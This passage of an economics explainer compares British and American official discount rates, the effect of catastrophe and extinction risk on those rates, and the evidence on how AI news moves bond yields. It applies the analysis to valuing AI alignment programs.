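The case for keeping a higher rate is that government bonds are very safe, while the benefits of regulation usually are not. If those benefits arrive mainly when people are already well off, the rate should include a risk premium, as Freeman and Groom later recommended for Britain. This supports a rate above 2% but does not show that it should be 7%, because the 7% figure also includes the taxes investors pay on their returns, which are government income rather than a measure of risk.

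### The return to 3% and 7%

The revised circular, which set a 2% rate, took effect for proposed rules on March 1, 2024, and for most final rules on January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the revised circular and reinstate the 2003 version.

The order aims to reduce the cost of regulation and contains no new evidence on interest rates. Because a regulation's costs usually come before its benefits, a higher discount rate makes new long-term rules look worse and the repeal of old ones look better.

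OIRA, the part of OMB that reviews regulations, confirms in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* that agencies must again use discount rates of both 3% and 7% in cost-benefit analysis. But to track progress under the order itself, OIRA uses only 7%. For this tracking, it adds up regulatory costs and cost savings but not benefits, and treats most rules as permanent.

In OIRA's example, a new rule costs $200 million a year for ever, while another measure saves $200 million once. At 7%, the permanent cost has a present value of $2.9 billion, and the one-off saving is equivalent to $14 million a year. OIRA argues that the choice of rate matters less here than in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because costs do not consistently come before or after savings.

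That is correct about timing, but the rate also determines how much permanent effects count relative to temporary ones. At 3%, the permanent cost would have a present value of $6.7 billion, while the saving would be worth only $6 million a year. Offsetting the new rule would take about 14 such savings at 7% and about 33 at 3%.

### What Circular A-94 governs

Another OMB document, Circular A-94, covers the analysis of federal programs, and OMB updates some of its rates every year. Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, gives real rates for 2026 that rise from 1.1% for three years to 1.6% for ten years and 2% for 20 or 30 years. Projects longer than 30 years can use the 30-year rate, so the rate does not decline at long horizons.

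These rates apply to decisions such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building, and to comparisons between ways of achieving the same result. For these decisions, the government mainly needs to know what it costs to borrow. Vought, OMB's director, states that the rates do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. Agencies use Circular A-4 for regulations. The 1992 text of Circular A-94 set a base rate of 7% for public investment, and Circular A-4 took its 7% rate from that text.

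A low rate in the annual list is therefore no evidence that the government values distant benefits at that rate. An agency would use 2% for a 30-year lease, which makes a payment of $1 billion in 30 years worth $552 million today. If the $1 billion is instead the benefit of a regulation, the same agency reports its value as $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%. But the annual list does weaken the case for 3%, because OMB derived that figure from government bond returns, which it now forecasts at 2% or less.

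The table lists the British and American rules by their status in early December 2026.

| Status | Guidance | Date | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Green Book, headline rate | Published October 28, 2026 | 3% |
| In force | Circular A-4, 2003 version | Issued September 17, 2003; reinstated under the order of January 31, 2025 | 3% and 7%, with an optional lower rate for effects on later generations |
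| In force | Accounting under Executive Order 14192 | Order signed January 31, 2025 | 7%, for costs and cost savings only |
| In force | Circular A-94, annual rates | Calendar year 2026 | 1.1% to 2%, for lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analysis only |
| Withdrawn | Green Book, old headline rate | 2003 to October 2026 | 3.5% |
| Withdrawn | Green Book, standard steps after year 125 | 2003 to 2018 | 2%, then 1.5% and 1% |
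| Withdrawn | Circular A-4, 2023 version | Issued November 9, 2023; revoked under the order of January 31, 2025 | 2%, declining from 2080 |
| Proposed; adoption unconfirmed | Freeman and Groom, later steps for standard projects | June 30, 2026 | 2.5% for years 31–75 and 2.25% for years 76–125, then explicit welfare analysis |

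## How catastrophe and extinction change the rate

For 23 years, the Green Book's 3.5% rate included one percentage point for the risk of catastrophe, which reduced the present value of every distant benefit. But only the risk of extinction is a reason to discount more, while the risk of a collapse that people survive is a reason to discount less.

### Opposite directions

Freeman and Groom give a ten-year example with pure time preference of 0.5%, a μ of 1, average growth of 2% and yearly volatility of 2.8%. Without disaster risk, the risk-free rate, which applies to a payment that doesn't depend on how the economy does, is 2.46%. They then add a 2% chance that consumption per person ends the decade about 39% below today's level. A pound does about twice as much good in that poorer world as after ten normal years, and the rate drops to 2.26%. Most of the drop comes from lower average growth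 and the rest from prudence.

Suppose instead that the 2% chance is of extinction. The expected value of a future pound falls by 2%, and the rate rises to 2.66%. A benefit of £1 billion in ten years is worth £782 million without any disaster risk, £798 million with the risk of collapse and £766 million with the risk of extinction.

A possible collapse is therefore a reason to save more for descendants, while possible extinction is a reason to save less. The net effect depends on the probability of each and on how far consumption would fall in a collapse. When μ is 1, the two effects cancel exactly if extinction and a collapse that halves consumption are equally likely.

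### How much the risk of collapse lowers the rate

The standard estimates, from the economist Robert Barro's 2006 work on rare disasters, are a 1.7% chance each year (p = 0.017) of a disaster that cuts consumption by 29% (b = 0.29). At those odds, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 58%.

Freeman and Groom calculate the change in the risk-free rate as

μp ln(1 − b) − ln[(1 − p) + p(1 − b)^(−μ)]

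With μ at 1.25, this lowers the rate by 1.63 percentage points, from 2.375% to 0.74%. Of that reduction, 0.73 points come from the first term, the effect of disasters on average growth, and 0.90 points come from the second, the higher value of a pound after a disaster.

Adding the two terms seems to count the average loss twice. After a 29% fall in consumption, a pound is worth 1.53 times as much as it would otherwise be. The risk of disaster therefore multiplies the expected value of next year's pound by 0.983 + 0.017 × 1.53, or about 1.009. This factor already includes the effect of lower consumption, and it lowers the rate by 0.90 points, not 1.63. Freeman and Groom's ten-year example has no separate term for lower average growth. If the growth figure in the Ramsey rule is a historical average that includes disaster years, the correct reduction is only 0.18 points.

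Falls in consumption have been milder in Britain than in Barro's numbers. Since 1831, British consumption per person has fallen by more than 5% in only five years (1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020), with an average loss of about 10%. From this record, Freeman and Groom estimate a reduction of about 0.75 points, or 0.4 without the double counting. They recommend a reduction of 0.5 points, which is close to the corrected figure. But this looks too large if their growth estimate of 1.5% already includes years like 2020, because the reduction should then be only a few hundredths of a point.

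These calculations also assume that the economy never recovers its losses, but consumption largely recovered after the pandemic. A short slump raises the value only of benefits that arrive during it, so it has little effect on the rate for a benefit 50 years away.

### What the 1% was supposed to cover

In the Green Book's formula, L is the allowance for catastrophe. In 2003, L covered events devastating enough to eliminate or radically change the returns from a policy, including major wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete. The 2018 edition added a small premium for benefits that rise and fall with national income, and the 2026 edition dropped the example of obsolescence. L stayed at 1% throughout these changes.

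Three of the four sources for the original 1% used the chance that an individual dies in a given year, which was 1.18% in Britain in 1975. But a government that cares about future people has no reason to discount their welfare because the people alive today will be dead. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with equal wellbeing, where a newborn replaces each person who dies. Everyone dies at 65 in the first society and at 70 in the second. Discounting by the death rate would give the future less weight in the first society, even though just as many people will be living there just as well.

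The fourth source concerned the end of humanity. A 1% yearly risk of extinction implies a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1%, which implies 9.5%. Freeman and Groom also convert the astronomer Martin Rees's remark about even odds for this century into a yearly risk of 0.7%. But Rees was giving the odds that civilization would avoid "a serious setback", which would include many collapses that people survive.

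The components of L belong in different parts of an appraisal:

| Risk | Effect on the discount rate | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The project becomes obsolete | None | Lower expected benefits |
| Individuals die and others replace them | None | Nowhere, unless the project changes death rates |
| Society becomes much poorer | Lowers it | The risk-free rate |
| Humanity becomes extinct | Raises it | A separate probability of survival |
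| Benefits arrive mainly in good times | Raises it | The risk premium |

Freeman and Groom find the mixture incoherent because a single positive number cannot represent both a risk that raises the rate and one that lowers it. In the rates they recommend, the 1% is only a risk premium.

### Projects that pay in bad times

A project's risk premium depends on how uncertain its payments are and on whether it pays more in a normal economy or in a collapse. In the ten-year example with a 2% chance of collapse, Freeman and Groom compare two projects that each pay an average of £100 million if the economy stays normal. One loses £200 million in a collapse because its costs continue after its benefits disappear. Its risk premium is 0.75 percentage points, so its discount rate is 3.01%. The other pays £500 million in a collapse. Its risk premium is −0.61 percentage points, so its discount rate is 1.65%.

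The second project has an expected payment of £108 million, which would be worth £86 million at the risk-free rate but is worth £92 million at 1.65%. Payment in a collapse makes up 9% of the expected payment but 17% of the present value, because the money arrives when people need it most. Without the risk of collapse, ordinary ups and downs in the economy would justify a premium of only about 0.1 percentage points.

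The 2026 review recommends a special schedule of discount rates for what it calls social insurance projects. The forward rate is 1.5% for the first 30 years, 1% for years 31 to 75 and 0.75% for years 76 to 125, with explicit welfare analysis after that. These rates are half a percentage point below the risk-free rate, while the rates for standard projects are one point above it. A benefit a century away is therefore worth more than four times as much under this schedule as under the one recommended for standard projects.

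Freeman and Groom's two main examples are pandemic preparedness programs, which can slow the spread of a disease and limit the damage to society, and counter-terrorism measures that can avert the largest attacks. To qualify for the lower rate, a project must bring its highest returns during severe economic decline. A department would need the Treasury's permission in advance, and Freeman and Groom want permission to be exceptional so that departments cannot claim the lower rate for ordinary projects. The schedule is a recommendation, so a department would also have to check whether the October 2026 guidance includes it.

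The half-point deduction is a compromise between two estimates. For a project that pays 80% more in a disaster than in normal times, the deduction is 0.7 points with Barro's numbers and a μ of 1.25, and about 0.3 points with British data.

### Would alignment work qualify?

The answer here applies Freeman and Groom's definition to alignment work, which is not among their examples.

Some AI safety work would help people during a collapse, for example by building backup systems that keep food and electricity supplies running after AI systems fail. The benefits of such work come when people are poor, so it fits the definition well.

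Most alignment work is meant to prevent the collapse instead, so if it succeeds, the economic decline never happens and the people who benefit are not poor. The same is true of counter-terrorism that averts an attack, which the review accepts as meeting the definition. The definition must therefore compare the world with the project to the world without it, and on that reading, preventing an AI-caused collapse also qualifies.

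A yearly deduction from the discount rate is still a poor way to value prevention. When μ is 1, preventing a halving of consumption is worth 1.39 times the value of the lost consumption at normal marginal utility, whether the collapse would come in five years or in 100. Taking half a percentage point off the rate multiplies the value by only 1.03 after five years and by 1.65 after 100, so it undervalues preventing an early collapse and overvalues preventing a late one.

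The case for the lower rate is weaker if AI makes people much richer before the collapse. Survivors who lose half their income may still be better off than people today, so an extra pound would not be unusually valuable to them. Alignment work can also make AI products more useful in normal times. That benefit probably grows with the economy, so its discount rate should include the ordinary risk premium.

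Preventing extinction does not meet the definition. The lower rate applies because a pound is worth more to people who have become poor, but extinction leaves nobody alive. The people who benefit from preventing it live in the world that survived, which may be prosperous.

The standard rate may be wrong for projects that prevent extinction. The 1% premium applies to benefits that rise and fall with national income, and the growth term in the Ramsey rule applies to money. The main benefit of preventing extinction is the welfare of people who would otherwise die or never be born. An analyst should discount that welfare only for the extinction hazard that remains after the work is done and perhaps for pure time preference.

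### When the extinction hazard is uncertain

If the yearly extinction hazard is a constant h, humanity survives for t years with probability e^(−ht), which has the same form as a discount factor. So when h is uncertain, averaging the survival probability over the possible values of h gives an effective hazard that falls with the horizon. The biologist Peter Sozou used this averaging to derive hyperbolic discounting in a 1998 paper. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* illustrates it with an animal's food store that a rival might raid. A raid takes one reward from the animal, whereas extinction ends every later benefit.

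Suppose the yearly hazard is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, and never changes. The average hazard is 0.55%. The effective hazard is the single constant hazard that would give the same chance of survival:

| Years | Chance of survival | Chance at a known 0.55% | Effective hazard | Hazard in that year, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 76% | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 64% | 58% | 0.45% | 0.36% |
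| 200 | 48% | 33% | 0.37% | 0.23% |
| 500 | 31% | 6% | 0.24% | 0.11% |

The figures in the last column fall because survival is evidence of a low hazard. After 500 years, the chance that the true hazard is 1% has dropped from one half to about 1%.

As with interest rates, the decline depends on the hazard persisting from year to year. If a new coin toss chose between 0.1% and 1% every year, the effective hazard would stay at about 0.55%. The hazard could also fall for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. If AI creates a dangerous period that people expect to end, the yearly hazard may be high for a few decades and low afterwards. Averaging over constant hazards would not account for this change.

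### When policy can lower the hazard

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. In its model, purely selfish people discount for both their own risk of death and the risk of extinction. People who care equally about their descendants can ignore individual deaths as long as births replace them, but they still discount for extinction, which births can't offset. With a constant population and no other reason to discount, their discount rate equals the extinction hazard. A society of such people that comes to believe the hazard is higher therefore becomes less willing to invest in the future, including in its own survival.

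Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for interventions that people believe will lower the hazard, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities or investing in safety research. This exception covers the same projects that the paradox is supposed to discourage.

An analyst who treats the extinction hazard as fixed can undervalue work that reduces it. Suppose population and welfare stay constant, pure time preference is 0.5% a year and the extinction hazard is 1% a year. The expected future is worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years of today's welfare. If alignment work permanently halves the hazard, the future is worth 100 years of welfare, a gain of about 33 years. An analyst who counts the improved chance of survival as a benefit, but still includes the old 1% hazard in the discount rate, gets a gain of only 10 years.

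The hazard that remains is a legitimate reason to discount, because preventing an AI catastrophe saves less if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon. But a higher initial hazard can strengthen the incentive to reduce it. In the same example, halving a hazard of 0.1% gains 15 years of welfare, halving 1% gains 33, and halving 5% gains 15. The gain peaks at a hazard of about 0.7%.

Freeman and Groom accept a fixed hazard only as a shortcut for a small background risk that policy cannot change. They recommend modeling the hazard directly if it changes over time, responds to policy or depends on economic conditions, all of which could be true of the hazard from AI.

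### Losses too large for a discount rate

Ordinary discounting is accurate only for small changes. For large ones, it can give a value that is too high or too low. Freeman and Groom consider a benefit of £10,000 per person in ten years, when people would otherwise consume £30,535 each. If μ is 2, ordinary discounting makes this benefit worth 10,000 times as much as a single pound received then. The most that people should pay for it is 37% less than that, because each additional pound is worth less than the one before.

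Large losses are worse than the ordinary method implies, because each additional pound lost hurts more than the last. This table shows the true loss of welfare as a multiple of what the ordinary method gives:

| Share of consumption lost | Multiple if μ = 1 | Multiple if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.65 | 100 |

Changing the discount rate cannot correct this error, which depends on the size of the loss, not its date. Few government projects are large enough for the error to matter. When μ is 2, a benefit must reach 5.6% of national consumption before the ordinary method is wrong by 10%. For 45 million British adults, that is about £77 billion a year, a threshold that a severe AI catastrophe would easily pass.

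### The dismal theorem

As the share lost approaches 100%, the multiples in the table grow without limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that if nobody can rule out such losses, the expected value of an extra pound in the future can be infinite, a result that became known as the dismal theorem. Taken literally, this would mean that people should give up almost everything today to deliver one certain pound to the future.

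Whether the expected value of a future pound is finite depends on how quickly probability falls compared with how quickly marginal utility rises as outcomes get worse. With μ at 2, a pound becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If each further halving is ten times less likely than the one before, worse outcomes contribute less and less to the expected value, so the total is finite. If each further halving is only three times less likely, each step contributes a third more than the last, and the total has no limit.

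Weitzman argued that limited knowledge makes the second case hard to avoid. If growth is normally distributed with a known variance, the chance of an extreme collapse shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite. But people have to estimate the variance from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a fat tail, which means extreme outcomes are still very unlikely but much more likely than under a normal distribution. More data reduces this problem, but no finite amount removes it.

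Weitzman's main example was global warming. He used 22 scientific studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils to estimate about a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and about a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He described these figures as extremely crude.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a limit on how bad the loss of civilization could be. The limit resembles the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. The policy recommendation depends heavily on the limit, and Weitzman thought uncertainty about it could matter more than the discount rate.

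The main reply came from the economist William Nordhaus. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) showed that a fat tail is enough only if marginal utility also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and rises fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities. That assumption has the absurd implication that people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Societies do not behave like this, and Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

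He also argued that the evidence did not show a fat enough tail. Evidence from ancient climates limits how strongly temperature could plausibly respond to carbon dioxide, and historical collapses in consumption did not have the distribution the theorem needs. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars.

Nordhaus's objection to infinite values applies equally to AI, but his evidence about the size of the tail does not, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. An analyst has to choose a probability of extinction and a finite value for what would be lost, and data can't narrow either choice much.

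Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. The worst asteroid collisions would not affect any decision if nothing could prevent them, even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite. Likewise, a worse possible outcome from AI strengthens the case for alignment work only if the work makes that outcome less likely or less severe.

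## How AI itself affects interest rates

Weitzman's argument for a falling discount rate applies to projects whose payoff does not depend on which rate turns out to be right. It may not apply to alignment work. AI powerful enough to threaten humanity may also be able to make the economy grow very fast, and fast growth usually brings high interest rates. The largest benefits of alignment work could then come in the worlds where discounting removes most of their value.

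### When the benefit depends on the rate

Suppose the rate is permanently either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, and a project has an expected benefit of 1 in year 50. One unit in year 50 is worth 0.61 today at 1% and 0.03 at 7%. The value of the project depends on which world the benefit arises in:

| Where the benefit arises | Benefit at 1% | Benefit at 7% | Present value | Certainty-equivalent rate |
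|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both worlds equally | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 2.29% |
| Only in the 7% world | 0 | 2 | 0.03 | 7% |
| Only in the 1% world | 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 1% |

The expected benefit is 1 in every row. If B is the benefit and D is the discount factor for year 50, the expected present value is

E[BD] = E[B] × E[D] + Cov(B, D)

Weitzman's rule gives the first term. The second is the covariance, which is negative when the benefit tends to be large in worlds where the discount factor is small. Here it is −0.29 in the second row and +0.29 in the third.

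The first row would apply to alignment work if the danger from AI, and the chance of averting it, were unrelated to economic growth. The second would apply if dangerous AI comes only with an economic boom. AI stalls in the slow world, so there is no catastrophe to prevent there, and the discount rate for alignment work is 7% at every horizon, however uncertain people are about the rate today. The third would apply if AI becomes dangerous without raising the rate, perhaps because it disrupts the economy or because its gains go to a few people. Alignment work is then worth almost twice what Weitzman's rule gives.

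Intermediate cases are more plausible. If 90% of the expected benefit arises in the 7% world, a benefit in year 50 has a present value of 0.09 and a certainty-equivalent rate of 4.9%. The rate is 3.3% for a benefit in year 100 and 2.2% for one in year 200. It still falls towards 1%, because the tenth of the benefit that arises in the 1% world eventually accounts for nearly all of the present value, but it takes centuries to get close.

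The second row also understates the value of preventing many of the losses that alignment work might prevent, because it fixes the benefit in pounds. If faster growth explains the whole gap between the two rates and μ is 1, people in year 50 are about 20 times as rich in the 7% world. A disaster that destroys 1% of their consumption therefore destroys 20 times as many pounds, but each pound has a twentieth of the present value, so preventing the disaster is worth the same today in both worlds. If μ is 2, preventing it is worth 22% as much in the 7% world as in the 1% world, compared with about 5% for a fixed sum.

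### Why growth and extinction should both raise rates

The best-known argument that powerful AI would raise interest rates comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They consider two extreme outcomes. Either AI does what people intend and world output grows by more than 30% a year, or AI drives humanity extinct.

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce, and the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. With an extinction hazard of h and a variance of v in yearly growth, the Ramsey rule becomes

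r = δ + h + μg − ½μ²v

Chow and colleagues set pure time preference at 1% and μ at 1. Growth of 1% then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Adding an extinction hazard of 5% a year to the slow-growth case would raise the rate to 7%.

The last term, prudence, lowers the rate. If AI makes some people's futures much better and others' much worse, the rate can fall even though average growth rises. With μ at 1, year-to-year volatility would need a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points to cancel five extra points of expected growth. If the uncertainty is about average growth over 50 years, 4.5 points is enough.

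Growth might also have no effect on interest rates if extra money stays just as useful as people get richer. That could happen if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbors', or if AI keeps inventing new goods worth buying. Extinction risk would still raise the rate in both cases.

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues combined bond yields with professional forecasts from 89 countries. On inflation-linked bonds, the ten-year real rate was about 0.6 points higher for each extra percentage point of expected economic growth. When they compared changes over time instead of levels, the average estimate was 0.53 points. At the second ratio, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would raise the rate by about 15 points, although nobody has observed growth near 30%. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other forces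 normally matter far more.

The evidence on how extinction risk affects saving and investment is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but the people studied expected society to continue after their deaths.

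Expected growth and extinction risk both raise interest rates, and it is impossible to tell from bond yields alone which is responsible. This makes it hard to use a market rate to value alignment work. Suppose the rate is 7% because investors see a 5% yearly chance of extinction. If alignment work removes that danger, the appropriate rate is 2%, and a benefit of 1 in year 50 is worth 0.37 today rather than 0.03. If the rate is 7% because of growth, this correction does not apply.

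### How much a low rate can rule out

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as an online post in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The first conclusion holds only if investors are fairly sure that transformative AI is coming. Suppose the 30-year real rate would be 2% without transformative AI, and investors see a 10% chance that explosive growth or extinction will make a bond's final payment almost worthless to them. The bond's price drops by 10%, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. On a 50-year bond, the increase is 0.21 points. For the 30-year yield to rise by 2.3 points, investors would have to put the chance at 50%.

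Weitzman's averaging applies to bond prices. A long bond gets nearly all its value from possible futures with low rates, so its price is little guide to how likely high rates are. A low long-term rate is therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a growth explosion, but only weak evidence that they consider one very unlikely.

### Bond yields around new models

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. They measured how yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, then did the same with 30 days on each side. To see what chance alone would produce,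 they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models, and remained six weeks afterwards. With a correction for testing many maturities, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about the release dates, gives 8% and 15%.

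Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, and the smaller changes around the second were statistically insignificant, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

This direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts for news of faster AI progress. In a simple model with μ at 2, the average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, respectively.

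Both totals are hard to believe. To fall by 2.9 points, the probability must have started at 2.9% or higher, and 2.9% a year implies a chance of nearly 60% over 30 years. Changes in the risk of extinction also can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally worthless, so a change in that risk should not affect their relative price, but the relative price did move at longer maturities. Andrews and Farboodi themselves regard the model's assumptions as implausible and turn to other explanations.

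The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to AI news. It cannot show whether investors expect AI to make people richer, and the sample is small for such a noisy market. Its thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to more than twice the length of the whole period, so they overlap heavily, especially in 2025.

The results also depend on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open-weight release. The net change across all 47 releases was close to zero. If investors were responding only to better AI, yields should have moved in the same direction after both kinds of release. Investors may instead care about who profits from the technology,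 or the release dates may coincide with other news.

### Three days or six weeks

Long windows pick up a lot of unrelated news, so Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used three-day windows around 26 releases. They studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Four estimates of it, all from bond prices, each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in these windows.

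Over the whole period, the same estimates rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021. News of model releases does not explain that rise, and news about government borrowing or monetary policy explains little of it. But the AI windows contain only 75 of about 1,400 trading days. Investors may have learned about AI's economic effects on the other days, from company earnings or from watching businesses adopt it. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that their method would not detect such gradual learning.

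Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase investment and reduce household saving, and has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down inflation by expanding what the economy can produce. Christensen and Rudebusch take Warsh's view to imply a lower natural rate.

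Heavy borrowing by AI companies could raise yields without any change in expected growth. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that these companies' bond issues had helped raise Treasury yields since the start of the year. By September, long-term yields were at multiyear highs. MSCI doubts in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) that AI debt explains much of the rise, because investors increasingly treat the bonds of large AI companies as ordinary corporate debt rather than as a substitute for Treasuries.

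### How a boom could lower the safe rate

One possible reason that yields fall on good news about AI is that the people who hold safe bonds are not the people who gain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca. When AI automates most human labor in the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the premium on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who rely on wages and safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more.

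In an earlier model by the same economist, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), interest rates by contrast rise substantially before the technology exists. Each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people value wealth for the control over AI it will bring. Small changes in who owns AI can thus reverse the sign of AI's effect on the safe rate.

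The newer model also undermines the idea of a single market rate. A benefit of £1 billion in 50 years would be worth £1 billion today at a rate of zero, but about £110,000 at 20%. Which rate applies depends on the risk premium, and therefore on whether the benefit comes when savers are poor or when shareholders are rich.

Another explanation is that faster growth improves the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026), Lustig, Kung and Paron pointed out that it raises tax revenue much more than public spending. When growth slows, spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost revenue. By their calculation, an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if markets priced this in fully.

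In that calculation, the real interest rate rises one for one with productivity growth in the long run. Treasury yields fall anyway because the government is better able to pay its debts, though Congress could offset this effect by cutting taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s. If the calculation is right, an analyst who lowered the discount rate in line with Treasury yields would be moving it in the wrong direction. Andrews and Farboodi offer some evidence against this account. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, although it should have fallen if investors had come to see the debt as safer.

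### A wider range of rates

For a world with powerful AI, then, serious models give safe rates from about zero to more than 30%. AI does widen the range of plausible long-run rates, although nobody has reliable probabilities for the new possibilities. The effect on present values depends on which end of the range gets wider. Suppose an analyst starts with rates of 1% and 7%, equally likely, and then gives a fifth of the total probability to a third rate:

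| Possible rates | £1 billion in 50 years | £1 billion in 100 years | Average rate | Spot rate for year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 7% | £318 million | £184 million | 4% | 1.69% |
| With a 20% chance of 31% | £255 million | £148 million | 9.4% | 1.91% |
| With a 20% chance of 0% | £455 million | £348 million | 3.2% | 1.06% |

The possibility of a 31% rate lowers the present value by a fifth, and raising that rate to 60% would not lower it further. Ten years at 31% remove 95% of the value of any later sum, so a short explosion in growth has nearly the same effect as a permanent one. The possibility of a zero rate matters more. It raises the present value by 43% at 50 years and 88% at 100, but only if the rate would stay near zero for the whole period.

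Adding either the 31% world or the 0% world leaves the spot rate for year 100 well below the average rate. The gap widens from 2.3 percentage points to 7.5 with the 31% world. It narrows slightly, to 2.1 points, with the 0% world, but the rate then eventually falls towards zero instead of 1%. This supports a declining schedule for public projects whose benefits have little to do with AI, but it does not determine how high the rates should be. If AI adds mainly high-rate worlds, the whole schedule should be higher than before.

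A discount schedule is the wrong tool for valuing alignment work, however uncertain the rate is, because it assigns one discount factor to each date and ignores the covariance between that factor and the work's benefits. In the example with rates of 1% and 7%, Weitzman's rule would overvalue the work about tenfold if its benefits came only in the high-rate world, and undervalue it by about half if they came only in the low-rate one. The analyst has to describe each scenario separately, with its probability, the benefit of the work, and the discount rate and the reason for it, before averaging the present values.

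The hardest input to estimate is how closely AI's danger is tied to its effect on growth. Andrews and Farboodi's model assumes that AI's effect on growth is independent of when an extreme outcome arrives. They concede that more effective AI would probably bring that date closer, but their bond data cannot show by how much.

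## What this does to the value of alignment work

Suppose a government is considering an alignment program that would cut the chance of a £100 billion loss by one percentage point, for an expected benefit of £1 billion. The present value of that benefit depends on when it arrives and which official discount rates the analyst uses.

### One program at nine sets of rates

These are the present values in £ million:

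| Rates | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 3.5% | 503 | 179 | 32 |
| Green Book until October 2026 | 503 | 197 | 51 |
| Green Book's new 3%, with the old later steps | 554 | 228 | 59 |
| 2026 review, standard projects | 554 | 251 | 78 |
| 2026 review, social insurance projects | 742 | 524 | 339 |
| Green Book rates for health and life, February 2026 | 742 | 496 | 276 |
| United States, 3% | 554 | 228 | 52 |
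| United States, 7% | 258 | 34 | 1.2 |
| United States, 2023 schedule (withdrawn) | 673 | 372 | 154 |

The highest value is about three times the lowest at 20 years, 15 times at 50 and nearly 300 times at 100. If the program costs £100 million and the benefit is 20 years away, it passes a cost-benefit test at all nine sets of rates. At 50 years, it fails only at 7%. At 100 years, it passes only at the social insurance rates, the health rates and the withdrawn American rates.

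The decline in the old Green Book rates explains little of this. Compared with a flat 3.5%, it adds nothing to present value before year 31, 10% at 50 years and almost 60% at 100. Lowering the flat rate from 3.5% to 3% adds 10% at 20 years, 27% at 50 and 62% at 100, which is more than the decline adds at each of those dates.

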